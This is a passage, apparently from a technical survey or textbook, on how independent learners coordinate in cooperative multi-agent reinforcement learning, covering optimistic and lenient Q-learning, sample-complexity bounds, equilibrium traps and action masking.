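So independent learners can still learn to coordinate with a penalty of −100, although the results of Claus and Boutilier might suggest otherwise. Slow cooling probably works because when one agent happens to favour action *a*, that action becomes more rewarding for the other, and the two preferences can then grow together. If cooling is too slow, this process doesn't finish. With a reduction of 0.2% per round, the temperature is still about 12 after 3,000 rounds, so choices between payoffs of 2 and 10 remain quite random. A designer could find the best schedule here by trying several, but Matignon and colleagues warn that a schedule that works for one task or algorithm may fail on another.

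### When agents adjust probabilities directly

*Policy-gradient* methods change the probabilities of actions directly, in whatever direction seems to increase the expected reward. They also have trouble with uncoordinated trials. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) showed this with N agents that each choose 0 or 1. Agent i chooses 1 with probability θ_i, which starts at 0.5. The reward R is 1 if every agent chooses 1, and 0 otherwise.

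The expected reward is J = θ_1 × θ_2 × … × θ_N. Its slope with respect to each θ_i is the product of the other N − 1 probabilities, which starts at 0.5^(N−1). This is positive, so every agent should raise its probability of choosing 1. The agents have no access to this formula and must estimate the slope from what happens. From one sample, agent i's estimate is

R × [a_i/θ_i − (1 − a_i)/(1 − θ_i)]

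where a_i is the action it took. At θ_i = 0.5, the bracket is +2 if the agent chose 1 and −2 if it chose 0. But R is zero unless all the agents chose 1, which happens with probability 0.5^N. One sample therefore gives a step in the right direction with probability 0.5^N: 1 in 1,024 for ten agents, and about 1 in a million for twenty. All the other samples give no step at all, rather than a wrong one.

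Lowe and colleagues state the result for a slightly different reward, which the team earns whenever all the actions match, including when they are all 0. With that reward, the slope at 0.5 is zero because the pull towards all ones cancels the pull towards all zeros, so no direction is right. In their proof, they switch to the reward used here.

If failures are penalised, the failed samples also change the agents' behaviour, often in the wrong direction. With ten agents and a reward of −1 for every failure, the true slope still points towards choosing 1, but each failed sample makes all the actions in it less likely, including the correct ones. Of the 1,024 equally likely joint actions, 387 would produce a step that is on balance in the right direction, 385 a step in the wrong direction, and 252 neither. The agents would need a very large number of samples to detect such a small difference.

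Bad luck in a small batch of samples can mislead even two agents. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (Corrado and Hanna, 2025) gives an example with two actions, A and B. Both agents earn 12 if they both choose A and 2 if they both choose B. If they choose differently, the one that chose A gets 0 and the other gets 6. The rewards are not always equal, but both agents prefer the same outcome. Against a random partner, A averages 6 and B averages 4, so the expected update favours A. But in four rounds there is a 1 in 16 chance that the agents never match. Every A then earns 0 and every B earns 6, so both agents may shift towards B, even if each has tried A and B equally often.

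Corrado and Hanna reduced such errors with a central sampler that favours joint actions the agents have tried too rarely. It needed 30 to 50% fewer samples than independent action choice to reach the same accuracy, and raised the probability of learning the best joint policy by 10 to 20%. They caution that central sampling may be hard with many agents, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially.

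More data would not remove every trap. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, consider two agents that earn 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 otherwise. If they choose a with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is

J = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 3pq

The slope is 3q − 1 for the first agent and 3p − 1 for the second. If p and q are both below 1/3, both slopes are negative, and even exact gradient steps lead the agents to (b, b), the worse outcome. Initial habits or a run of misleading samples could put both probabilities in this range. Choosing uniformly at random does not itself create this danger, because at p = q = 0.5 both slopes are positive and the agents move towards (a, a).

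### Discounting bad outcomes

Since teammates cause many of the bad outcomes, an agent can give those outcomes less weight. Claus and Boutilier tried this with joint-action learners in the penalty game with k = −10. When each agent rated an action by its best possible payoff, the agents did poorly, because actions a and c both had a best payoff of 10 and the agents had no basis for choosing between them. When each agent also considered how likely its partner was to choose the matching action, they reached a best outcome every time.

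Independent learners can't observe the partner's actions, but they can treat high and low rewards differently. Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller introduced in 2000, raises an action's estimate after a better result and ignores worse ones. In the climbing game, the estimates rise to 11 for a, 7 for b and 6 or 5 for c, depending on the agent, so both agents choose a. To avoid combining actions from different but equally good outcomes, each agent keeps its current choice until another action has a strictly higher estimate.

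*Hysteretic Q-learning* is less extreme. It uses a step size α when a result is better than the current estimate and a smaller one, β, when it is worse. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) places it between ordinary Q-learning, which it becomes as β approaches α, and distributed Q-learning, which it becomes as β approaches 0 and α approaches 1.

In *lenient learning*, agents ignore most low rewards at first, when their teammates are still choosing almost at random, and learn from more of them later. In Wei and Luke's version, every action has its own temperature T, which starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% each time the agent uses the action. The agent always learns from a reward at least as high as its estimate, and learns from a lower one with probability 1 − e^(−1/(θT)), where θ sets the degree of leniency. With θ = 1, it learns from only 2% of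 lower rewards at the start. After about 780 uses of the action, T has fallen to 1 and the agent learns from 63% of them.

Matignon and colleagues compared several independent learners over 500 trials per game, with settings tuned for each. Two of the methods need a short explanation. *Recursive FMQ* shifts an action's rating between its average reward and its highest reward, depending on how often the highest one occurs. *WoLF-PHC* adjusts its policy slowly while it is doing better than its past average and quickly while it is doing worse. The table gives the share of trials in which the agents learned a best joint action:

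| Method | Penalty game, k = −100 | Climbing game | Climbing game, random reward for (b, b) | Climbing game, all rewards random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 97% | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| WoLF-PHC | 0% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 7% | not tested |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |

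The optimistic methods solve both games when the payoffs are fixed, but they do badly when payoffs are random. In the third version of the game, (b, b) pays 14 or 0 with equal probability. Its average is still 7, but an agent that remembers only its best results rates b at 14 and a at 11. The agent can't tell whether a zero came from a teammate's mistake or from chance. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) connects optimism with risk-seeking, which fits this failure because a risk-seeking agent prefers variable payoffs whatever causes the variation.

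Lenient learners do better because they become less optimistic over time. Panait and colleagues tracked two of them in the game in which all rewards are random. Both agents first rated b at about 14 and chose it often. This lowered b's temperature, so they ignored fewer of its zero rewards and their estimate fell. The agents then tried other actions, and a's temperature was still high enough for them to ignore most of its penalties. They settled on (a, a), where the reward is 10 or 12. An average of 935 out of 1,000 runs ended this way.

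Wei and Luke found a similar pattern with 10,000 runs per method. On the game with all rewards random, their lenient learner succeeded in 90% of runs, against 39% for distributed, 26% for hysteretic and 18% for ordinary Q-learning. The hysteretic result is well above the 0% in the survey by Matignon and colleagues, so tuning matters. But in both comparisons, hysteretic Q-learning did much worse than with fixed rewards.

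Random transitions between states cause similar errors, because an optimistic agent may credit its action for a lucky move to a good state. In a game that Wei and Luke designed to combine such transitions with relative overgeneralisation, the lenient learner succeeded in 73% of runs and ordinary Q-learning in 53%. Distributed and hysteretic Q-learning succeeded in only 23% and 27%, so their optimism lowered performance in this game.

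The same ideas carry over to neural networks, with some complications. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also reports that hysteretic learners do well when the environment is deterministic and less well when rewards are random. Deep learners usually store past experiences and train on them repeatedly, so an agent may replay an early failure long after its teammates have improved. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a lenient version in which the agent stores each experience with the leniency that applied at the time, so an early failure continues to have little influence on later training.

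*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applies optimism to policy gradient methods, which often use an *advantage*, an estimate of how much better an action turned out than expected. A negative advantage normally makes the action less likely. Zhao and colleagues set negative advantages to zero, so that only actions that turn out better than expected change the policy. Their method found the best joint actions in matrix games. On 19 other tasks, including simulated robots and a cooking game, it beat strong alternatives on 13 and matched them on the rest. Optimistic deep Q-learning did less well in their experiments, because neural networks already tend to overestimate action values and optimism adds to the error. They also proposed shrinking negative advantages instead of removing them, which they expected to help when rewards are random, but they did not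 test this.

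## Guarantees of a stable joint action and of the best one

The climbing game has only nine joint actions, so optimistic learners can try all of them many times. In a larger team, the agents may never try the best joint action, in which case optimism can't help them keep it. How long the search takes depends on what the agents know about the task in advance.

### One rewarded combination

In the *hidden-combination game*, N agents each choose one of A actions. Before play begins, a random draw selects one of the A^N joint actions. That joint action earns the team 1, and every other joint action earns 0. The agents know these rules but not which joint action was drawn.

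Until the first success, every trial returns 0, which tells the agents only that this joint action is wrong. A method that makes no random choices therefore works through a fixed list of joint actions until it reaches the right one. The right one is equally likely to be anywhere on the list. If the list has no repeats, the average number of trials is

(1 + 2 + … + A^N)/A^N = (A^N + 1)/2

Repeating a joint action can only make the search longer. A method that makes random choices is equivalent to picking one of these lists at random, so it can't have a lower average either. If the agents choose uniformly at random and allow repeats, they need A^N trials on average.

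Five agents with six actions each need on average about 3,889 random trials to find one particular combination of actions if no trial is repeated, and 7,776 if repeats are allowed. After 1,000 different trials, the team has a 13% chance of having found it. For seven agents, the chance is 0.4%.

This argument doesn't depend on limits to memory, computing power or communication, so it applies even if one central program controls the whole team. As Foster, Foster and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making*, a lower bound for centralised learners also applies to decentralised ones, because a central program can always imitate separate learners.

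The same growth appears in tasks with many states and random outcomes. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) cites a lower bound for a single agent with A actions, S states and episodes of H steps. To get within τ of the best possible total reward, the agent needs on the order of H³SA/τ² episodes. If the agent instead has A^N actions, each action can be written as a string of N digits, with each digit chosen by a different team member. This turns the single-agent problem into a cooperative task, so without further knowledge of the task a team needs on the order of H³SA^N/τ² episodes.

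### Learning an equilibrium with far fewer samples

Several theoretical results seem to contradict this. Jin and colleagues call the exponential growth of the joint action space the "curse of multiagents", and they prove that their algorithm, V-learning, avoids it. The number of episodes V-learning needs depends on the largest number of actions that any one agent has, and hardly at all on the number of agents.

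V-learning and similar algorithms learn an equilibrium, which is the natural goal when agents have conflicting rewards and no joint policy is best for everyone. Most of these results concern a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which agents may coordinate their random choices through a shared random signal instead of making them independently, as in an ordinary (Nash) equilibrium. For example, two robots at a narrow door could use a shared coin flip to decide which goes first. The arrangement is an equilibrium if no agent could do better on average by ignoring the signal and following a fixed plan of its own.

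Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) review these results in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. They assume a simulator in which the learner can try any joint action in any state. The most direct method tries every joint action in every state many times, builds an estimated model of the game and computes an equilibrium of that model. The number of samples is proportional to the product of the agents' action counts. Better algorithms replace the product with a sum or a maximum. The table below omits constants and logarithmic factors, and each entry in its second column is multiplied by S/τ².

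| Method | Samples grow with | Action term, 5 agents with 6 actions | Action term, 10 agents with 10 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the whole game | H⁴ × product of action counts | 7,776 | 10 billion |
| Q-FTRL | H⁴ × sum of action counts | 30 | 100 |
| V-learning | H⁶ × largest action count | 6 | 10 |
| Lower bound for any method | H⁴ × largest action count | 6 | 10 |

A learner that takes fewer samples than the lower bound fails with probability at least 1/4 in at least one game. Q-FTRL matches the bound when the number of agents is fixed, but the number of samples it needs grows in proportion to team size, while the bound does not. No one has yet closed this gap. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the bound is the true limit, because V-learning already achieves the same dependence on the number of actions, although it scales worse with episode length.

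*Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) extends this kind of result to agents that prepare for the worst case within a range of possible environments. The number of samples again depends on the largest number of actions available to any one agent, but grows as 1/τ⁴ instead of 1/τ².

### How the algorithms avoid the product

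Both algorithms rely on *no-regret learning*. An agent's regret is the extra reward it would have earned by choosing its single best fixed action in every round, with everyone else's actions unchanged. If R is the reward, a_t the joint action in round t, and a_t with b the same joint action after agent i switches to b, then agent i's average regret over T rounds is

max over b of (1/T) Σ [R(a_t with b) − R(a_t)]

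A no-regret learner makes this average shrink towards zero (or below) whatever the other agents do. Suppose every agent has reduced its average regret to at most τ, and the agents then use a shared random number to pick one of the T past rounds and repeat what they did in it. An agent that ignored the number and always chose b would gain at most τ on average, because its expected gain is the average in the formula. The agents have therefore found a coarse correlated equilibrium to within τ.

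Each agent only has to compare its own A actions against whatever the others do. With standard no-regret methods, average regret after T rounds is roughly proportional to √(A/T), so the number of rounds needed to bring it down to τ grows as A/τ², however many other agents there are. No agent has to estimate the value of joint actions that the team doesn't play.

V-learning extends this idea to tasks with many states. Each agent runs a separate no-regret learner for every state s and step h, and also keeps an estimate V_h(s) of its total reward from that point on. The estimates start at the highest possible value. After receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent updates its estimate:

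V_h(s) ← (1 − α_t) V_h(s) + α_t [r + V_{h+1}(s′) + β_t]

Here t is the number of visits so far to state s at step h, and α_t = (H + 1)/(H + t) is the step size. The bonus β_t keeps the estimate optimistic while the agent has little experience. The agent also passes r + V_{h+1}(s′) to the no-regret learner for that state and step, which updates the probabilities of the agent's own actions. The agent therefore stores one value per state and step, needs no table of joint actions, and doesn't have to observe what its teammates do.

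The agents need no communication to train, but to use what they learned, they must all receive the same random seed at the start of an episode. They use the seed to select the same past episodes and repeat the policies they followed then. Without it, they would mix policies from different episodes and could lose coordination.

Li, Chi and colleagues (2022) introduced Q-FTRL in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model*. In each round, the algorithm uses a simulator to test each agent's actions one by one while the other agents draw theirs from their current policies. For five agents with six actions each, a round takes 30 tests per state, compared with 7,776 to cover every joint action. Each agent then shifts probability towards the actions with the best record, with a penalty that stops it from committing to one action too early. This rule is called *follow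 the regularised leader* (FTRL).

### Stable but worthless

The hidden-combination game shows why these results don't contradict the lower bound on finding the best joint action. With five agents and six actions each, the joint actions fall into three groups:

| Agents with the wrong action | Joint actions | Reward | Can one agent improve the result alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | No |
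| One | 25 | 0 | Yes |
| Two or more | 7,750 | 0 | No |

If two or more agents have the wrong action, correcting only one of them still earns 0. No agent can gain by changing alone, so the joint action is an equilibrium. Of the 7,776 joint actions, 7,750 are equilibria of this kind, and all of them earn 0. An algorithm guaranteed only to find an equilibrium may return any one of them.

Real algorithms usually guarantee only an approximate equilibrium, and in this game even random play by an untrained team is one. If all five agents choose uniformly at random, they succeed with probability 1/7,776. An agent that knew its correct action could raise this to 1/1,296 by always choosing it, a gain of about 0.00064, so random play is an equilibrium to within 0.001. Ruling it out would require a tolerance τ below (A − 1)/A^N. Because the sample counts above grow as 1/τ², they would then grow exponentially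 with team size. The 7,750 worthless joint actions would still qualify, because they are exact equilibria.

A team of low-regret agents can fail completely for the same reason. Regret measures what an agent could have gained by changing only its own action. If its four teammates never all choose their correct actions in the same round, the agent has no regret, even though the team has earned nothing.

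### Gradient steps and convergence to the best policy

*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar guarantee for independent policy-gradient learners. A *Markov potential game* has a single function Φ such that when any one agent changes its policy, that agent's expected reward changes by exactly as much as Φ. Every cooperative task is a game of this kind, with the team's expected reward as Φ.

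When each agent takes a gradient step on its own reward, the steps together move the team uphill on Φ. The agents eventually reach a point where Φ is almost flat in every direction they can move. Leonardos and colleagues prove that each agent's policy is then nearly a best response to the others' policies, which makes the joint policy an approximate Nash equilibrium. With exact gradients, the number of steps grows as 1/τ² and only linearly with the number of agents. With gradients estimated from sampled episodes, it grows as 1/τ⁶.

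However, Leonardos and colleagues state that learning converges to one of the flat (stationary) points, "not necessarily to the absolute maximum". In the hidden-combination game, as in the example from Lowe and colleagues, each agent's slope is the product of its teammates' probabilities of choosing correctly. If two agents have stopped choosing their correct actions, every agent has at least one teammate whose probability is zero, so every slope is zero and no agent changes its policy.

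The bound for exact gradients also contains a factor D², where D measures how much more often some joint policy visits a state than the assumed starting distribution selects it. D can be very large if the starting distribution rarely selects the states that matter. Even when starts are spread evenly over all S states, D can be as large as S, which often grows exponentially with the number of agents.

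The equilibrium can still be good in practice. Leonardos and colleagues tested eight agents, each choosing among four locations, which gives 65,536 joint actions. Agents preferred crowded locations, but if more than four gathered in one place, everyone moved to a state with much lower rewards. In all the runs, the agents learned to split evenly between the two best locations, which gave the highest reward without triggering the penalty. This task has much more structure than the hidden-combination game, because rewards depend on how many agents choose each location, and an agent can often improve its reward by moving alone.

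Some independent learners are guaranteed to reach the best joint policy. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2019) gives one such algorithm. The agents observe the full state but not each other's actions. They estimate the value of their current policies with a form of Q-learning and explore other policies on a slower timescale. The guarantee applies in the long run, so it is compatible with the lower bound. In the hidden-combination game, these learners still need at least (A^N + 1)/2 trials on average to find the reward.

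### Hard even when the rules are known

In the hidden-combination game, the only obstacle is missing information, but finding a good joint action can be hard even when the agents know the reward for every joint action. *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (Barman and Ligett, 2015) shows that, in games with many players whose rewards follow from a short description, it is NP-hard to find a coarse correlated equilibrium with a higher total reward than the worst one. This means that no efficient algorithm can find one in every such game unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

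A simple cooperative game shows how this can happen. Each agent controls one variable in a logical formula and chooses "true", "false" or "pass". The team earns 1 if nobody passes and the choices make the formula true, and 0 otherwise. With at least two agents, everyone passing is an equilibrium that earns 0. A better equilibrium exists only if some set of choices makes the formula true, and deciding whether one exists is a standard NP-complete problem. Even agents that know the whole formula have no known efficient way to find a joint action that earns 1.

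Partial observation makes planning harder still. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) analyses planning with a complete model of the task and a fixed number of steps, where each agent acts only on its own observations. With two or more agents, deciding whether a joint policy can reach a given total reward is *NEXP-complete*, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. The same problem can be solved in polynomial time for a single agent that observes the full state.

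The difficulty arises because an agent's policy must specify an action for every possible history of observations. With two possible observations per step, there are 1,024 histories after ten steps. If the agent has six actions, there are 6^1,024, or roughly 10^797, ways to assign actions to those histories alone. The agents can't choose these assignments separately, because the value of one agent's plan depends on how its teammates respond to observations it doesn't receive. This result already holds for two agents, so the difficulty is separate from the growth of A^N with team size.

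### What structure makes possible

These are worst-case results, and many tasks are easier because their parts interact in limited ways. In *aggregative games*, for example, each player's reward depends only on its own action and a short summary of everyone's actions. Barman and Ligett give an efficient algorithm for these games that finds an approximate correlated equilibrium with nearly the best total reward. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) considers planning for teams whose combined observations reveal the full state. This problem is NEXP-complete in general, but NP-complete if each agent's actions affect only its own part of the state and its own observations. If the team also has a single shared goal state and equal action costs, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

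A small change to the hidden-combination game can remove the exponential search. Suppose the team earns 1/5 for each agent that chooses its correct action. Starting from any joint action, the agents can change one agent's action at a time and keep each change that raises the reward. Each agent has five alternatives to test, so the team finds the full combination in at most 1 + 5 × 5 = 26 trials, compared with up to 7,776 in the original game. The best joint action is now the only equilibrium, because any agent with a wrong action can raise the reward by correcting it alone.

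In the original game, the same procedure would usually receive 26 rewards of zero and learn almost nothing. A method can do better than trying all A^N joint actions only by exploiting structure that the task has, such as rewards that separate into contributions from individual agents.

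## Limiting the actions of each agent

One way to shrink the joint action set is to give each agent fewer actions. If each of N agents has B actions instead of A, the number of joint actions falls from A^N to B^N. This reduction, by a factor of (A/B)^N, is very large for a big team, but the number of joint actions still grows exponentially with N.

| Team | Actions per agent | Joint actions before | Joint actions after | Reduction factor |
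|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents | 6 → 2 | 7,776 | 32 | 243 |
| 7 agents | 6 → 2 | 279,936 | 128 | 2,187 |
| 20 agents | 6 → 2 | 3.7 × 10^15 | about 1 million | 3.5 × 10^9 |
| 80 marines | 17 → 2 | 2.7 × 10^98 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^74 |

For five agents, this can solve the problem. If the one rewarded joint action is among the 32 that remain, random choice finds it in 32 steps on average. The reduction is by far the largest for the 80 marines, but a computer testing a million joint actions per second would still need about 38 billion years to get through those that remain.

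Cutting each agent's actions from A to B reduces the number of joint actions as much as shrinking the team from N agents to N × log B/log A. For a cut from 17 actions to 2, log B/log A is about 0.24, so making the team about four times as large cancels the reduction. For example, 80 marines with 2 actions each have roughly as many joint actions as 20 marines with 17 each.

Having fewer actions also helps agents that explore with epsilon-greedy, because each agent randomly picks any given action with probability ε/B instead of ε/A. In the earlier example of five agents with ε = 0.1, where three had to switch at the same step, cutting each agent's actions from six to two shortens the average wait from 257,000 steps to about 8,900.

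Farquhar and colleagues considered limiting each agent's actions for their StarCraft teams, but noted that the joint action space would still grow exponentially with the number of agents. Instead, they made nearby agents take the same action.

### How many actions a team can afford

Suppose a team can afford to try at most M joint actions. Then B^N can't exceed M, so each agent can have at most M^(1/N) actions. With a budget of one million:

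| Agents (N) | M^(1/N) | Actions each agent can have |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 15.8 | 15 |
| 7 | 7.2 | 7 |
| 10 | 3.98 | 3 |
| 19 | 2.07 | 2 |
| 20 | 1.995 | 1 |
| 80 | 1.19 | 1 |

With 20 or more agents, the limit is below two actions per agent, so no agent has a choice. A larger budget doesn't help much, because each doubling allows only one more agent with two actions. Even a budget of one trillion covers only 39 such agents. A designer could give 19 agents two actions each and fix the behaviour of the others, but then most of a large team has nothing to learn at that step.

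Learning can also fail when each agent has only two actions. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing What Not to Do*, analyse a game in which N agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns r₁ if all of them choose 1. If only m of them do, it loses m × r₂. Suppose the agents share one policy that chooses 1 with probability θ. The expected reward is then

J = (r₁ + N r₂) θ^N − N r₂ θ

The slope is positive only if θ is above [r₂/(r₁ + N r₂)]^(1/(N−1)). Below this threshold, gradient steps lead the agents to choose 0. With r₁ = r₂ = 1, the threshold is 0.33 for two agents, 0.64 for five and 0.95 for eighty. If θ starts at a uniformly random value between 0 and 1, the team reaches the best outcome with probability 67%, 36% and 5% respectively. A team of four or more agents that starts at θ = 0.5 fails to reach it.

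### What a restriction can leave out

Restricting each agent's actions helps only if it keeps the joint actions that matter. Suppose a designer who knows nothing about the task randomly keeps B of the A actions available to each of N agents. Any particular joint action survives with probability (B/A)^N. If five agents go from six actions to two, the joint action space shrinks by a factor of 243, but the only rewarded joint action has just a 1 in 243 chance of surviving. If it is removed, the team cannot succeed however long it trains.

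Useful pruning therefore requires knowledge of the task, and that knowledge must be more reliable for larger teams. If a designer keeps the right action for each agent with probability 0.95, and mistakes for different agents are independent, the best joint action remains available 77% of the time with five agents but only 1.7% with eighty. Applying a single rule to identical agents reduces this problem, because the rule tends to be right or wrong for all of them together.

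In the climbing game, the effect of removing an action depends on which one is removed. If both agents lose action a, the best payoff they can get falls from 11 to 7. If they lose b instead, the penalties of −30 disappear. Against a random partner, a then averages 5.5 and c averages 2.5, so even ordinary independent learners would tend towards the payoff of 11. Removing an action can therefore correct misleading averages as well as shorten the search, but the designer would have to know which action to remove.

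Restricting the agents' actions can never raise the best achievable value. But Liu, Yang and colleagues prove that for any joint policy, some pruning rule removes at least one action in some situation without doing harm. For example, the rule could remove an action that the policy never uses. The proof shows that such a rule exists, but a designer still has to find it.

Experiments in competitive games also suggest that the effect of removing actions depends heavily on which ones are removed. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes an adversary that learned which actions to take away from a player in variants of Leduc, a small poker game. Its choices were up to 4.8 times as damaging as removing a comparable amount at random.

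### Masks based on the rules

The safest actions to remove are those that the rules make useless in the current state, such as lifting when there is nothing to lift. An *action mask* lists the actions that are valid in that state. The lifting robots would need something like this, because a fixed list of only "lift" and "stay" would prevent them from ever reaching the object.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) explains how masks work in a neural network. The network gives each action a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The mask replaces the score of every invalid action with a large negative number, such as −10^8, so its probability becomes practically zero. If four actions have equal scores, each has probability 0.25. If one is invalid, the other three have probability one third each. The learning update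 leaves the invalid action's score unchanged.

They tested masks in a simple real-time strategy game, where one learner had to harvest resources by commanding its units. At each step it had to choose a map cell containing a unit it could command, and usually only two cells were valid. A random choice had a 1 in 8 chance of being valid on a 4 × 4 map, but only 1 in 288 on a 24 × 24 map. The masks used the game's rules to exclude invalid choices of unit and attack target.

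With masks, the learner scored 40 on all four map sizes and solved the task within 9 to 18% of the training time. Huang and Ontañón also tried replacing the masks with penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for invalid actions. On the smallest map, the learner also scored 40 with the best penalty. On the three larger maps, none of the four penalties gave an average score above 1.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason why learners without masks do badly. When an action is invalid in the states that an agent visits early on, training lowers its probability there. Because the network uses the same parameters for all states, the probability also falls in states the agent hasn't reached yet, including those where the action is essential. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the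 probability in these unvisited states falls exponentially.

In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the action "descend" works only on a staircase. Without masks to block invalid actions, the probability of choosing it on a staircase fell from about 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. The agents eventually recovered, and with the strongest of three network designs they scored 43.9, against 45.6 with masks. Masks therefore helped mainly by speeding up learning.

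These experiments had only one agent, but the effect could be much worse in a team. Suppose that, before any of seven robots reaches the object, each becomes 100 times less likely to choose "lift". If they choose independently, a joint lift becomes 100^7 = 10^14 times less likely.

Agents can also come to depend on their masks. When Zabounidis and colleagues took the masks away after training, the score in Craftax fell from 45.6 to −0.9. They brought it back to 43.2 by training the network to predict which actions were valid and using its predictions as masks.

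Masks can sometimes reduce the exponent, because an agent with only one valid action multiplies the number of joint actions by one. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) uses this in the Spatial Task Allocation Testbed (STAT), a simulation in which agents choose tasks, travel to them and carry them out. With m tasks, each agent nominally has m + 3 actions: one for selecting each task, plus idle, move and execute. The rules mask most of these. A travelling agent can only move, a working agent can only execute, and an agent that is free to choose can select only tasks that nobody has taken.

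If n agents are free to choose among m available tasks, there are m^n joint actions. The largest team that Cardei and colleagues tested had nine agents and 25 tasks. Without masks, there would be 28^9, or about 1.1 × 10^13, joint actions at every step. With masks, there are still 25^9, or about 3.8 × 10^12, at the start, when all nine agents are free. Later, when two agents are free and ten tasks remain, there are only 100. The exponent is the number of agents making a decision, which falls well below the team size once most agents are busy.

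These masks depend on the state before the agents choose, so they can't stop two free agents from selecting the same task at the same step. When that happens, STAT gives the task to the closer agent and makes the other one wait. The masks may also exclude the best plan. A free agent must select a task if any is available, so it can't leave a distant task for a teammate who is about to finish work near that task.

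### Coarse versions of continuous actions

Many machines have continuous controls, such as the force of a motor. A designer can reduce these to a few settings for early training and add finer ones later. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on two standard control problems. In Acrobot, a motor swings a two-part pendulum upwards. In Mountain Car, a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing to reach it within 500 steps, with an additional penalty for using force.

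The coarsest set contained two actions, a full push in either direction. At each further level, every action split into two, one with the same force and one with half of it, so the number of actions doubled. The paper's formula gives 1, 2 and 4 actions for the three sets, which also doubles each time but doesn't match the two pushes described at the coarsest level.

Over ten random seeds, agents trained with either of the two coarser sets learned to reach the goal but used a lot of force. Agents that started with the finest set almost never reached it and learned to save force instead. Reducing epsilon four times more slowly did not help. Agents that started with the coarsest set and moved to finer ones found the goal early, then learned a slower route that used less force.

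Both tasks have only one agent, so there is no joint action set. Even the finest action set had fewer than ten actions, so the number of actions alone can't explain the failure. More likely, weaker pushes build up less momentum and let the agent do almost nothing for a smaller penalty. The experiments show that a well-chosen restriction can make exploration much easier for a single agent, but they don't test whether it is enough for a large team.

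*Growing Q-Networks* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to simulated robots with up to 38 separate controls. Each control started with 2 settings, which increased to 3, 5 and finally 9, either on a fixed schedule or when performance stopped improving. As with 38 agents, two settings per control give 2^38, or about 275 billion, combinations, and nine give about 1.8 × 10^36. Seyde and colleagues point out that Farquhar and colleagues listed every combination in their control experiments, which limited them to simple tasks. *Growing Q-Networks* instead estimates a value for each setting of each control and averages these values across controls, so it needs only 9 × 38 = 342 values at the finest level.

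In tasks that penalised large movements, the growing method explored better than a version that had 9 settings from the start, and finished with better performance than a version that kept 2. The gains were clearest when a simulated humanoid had to stand or walk. However, 2 settings were too coarse for a robot arm whose controls set its speed. The arm performed well only after finer settings became available, and growing from 9 settings to 65 worked better than staying at 9.

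*Coarse-to-fine* methods narrow the action each time the agent makes a choice, instead of adding settings during training. In *Continuous Control with Coarse-to-fine Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent divides the range of a control into B intervals, picks the one with the highest value, and divides that interval in the same way, for L levels in total. With B = 3 and L = 3, it can choose among 27 settings by comparing only 9 values. This makes choosing faster, but all 27 settings are still possible. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026) warns that errors add up across levels and that the agent can't correct a wrong choice made at an early level.

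### Roles with their own lists of actions

In the methods above, a designer or the rules decide which actions to remove. In *RODE* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), the algorithm divides the actions into *roles*, each with its own shorter list. A neural network learns to predict how each action changes an agent's observation and the team's reward. After 50,000 training samples, the algorithm groups actions with similar effects, and each group becomes the list for one role. The lists stay fixed for the rest of training, which usually lasts two million steps. Every few steps, each agent selects a role and can take only that role's actions until the next selection.

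In one StarCraft II scenario, six units fought 24 identical enemies. Each unit had 30 actions: one attack for each enemy, four moves, stopping and doing nothing. The algorithm found three clear groups of actions: attacks, moves towards the enemy and moves away from it. If all six units take a role that contains only the two moves towards the enemy, they have 2^6 = 64 joint actions, compared with 30^6 = 729 million when every action is available. If they all take a role that contains only the 24 attacks, they still have 24^6, or about 191 million.

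The roles together contain every action, so RODE does not permanently remove any. If the roles' action lists don't overlap, adding up the joint actions for every possible assignment of roles gives A^N again. RODE helps by having agents explore a few related actions for several steps instead of choosing from the whole list each time, but they also have to learn which roles work well together.

Wang and colleagues compared RODE with five other methods on 14 StarCraft II scenarios, with eight random seeds each. RODE had the highest median win rate on ten, including all nine in the benchmark's hard and super hard categories. On the five easy scenarios, it typically needed more training than other methods.

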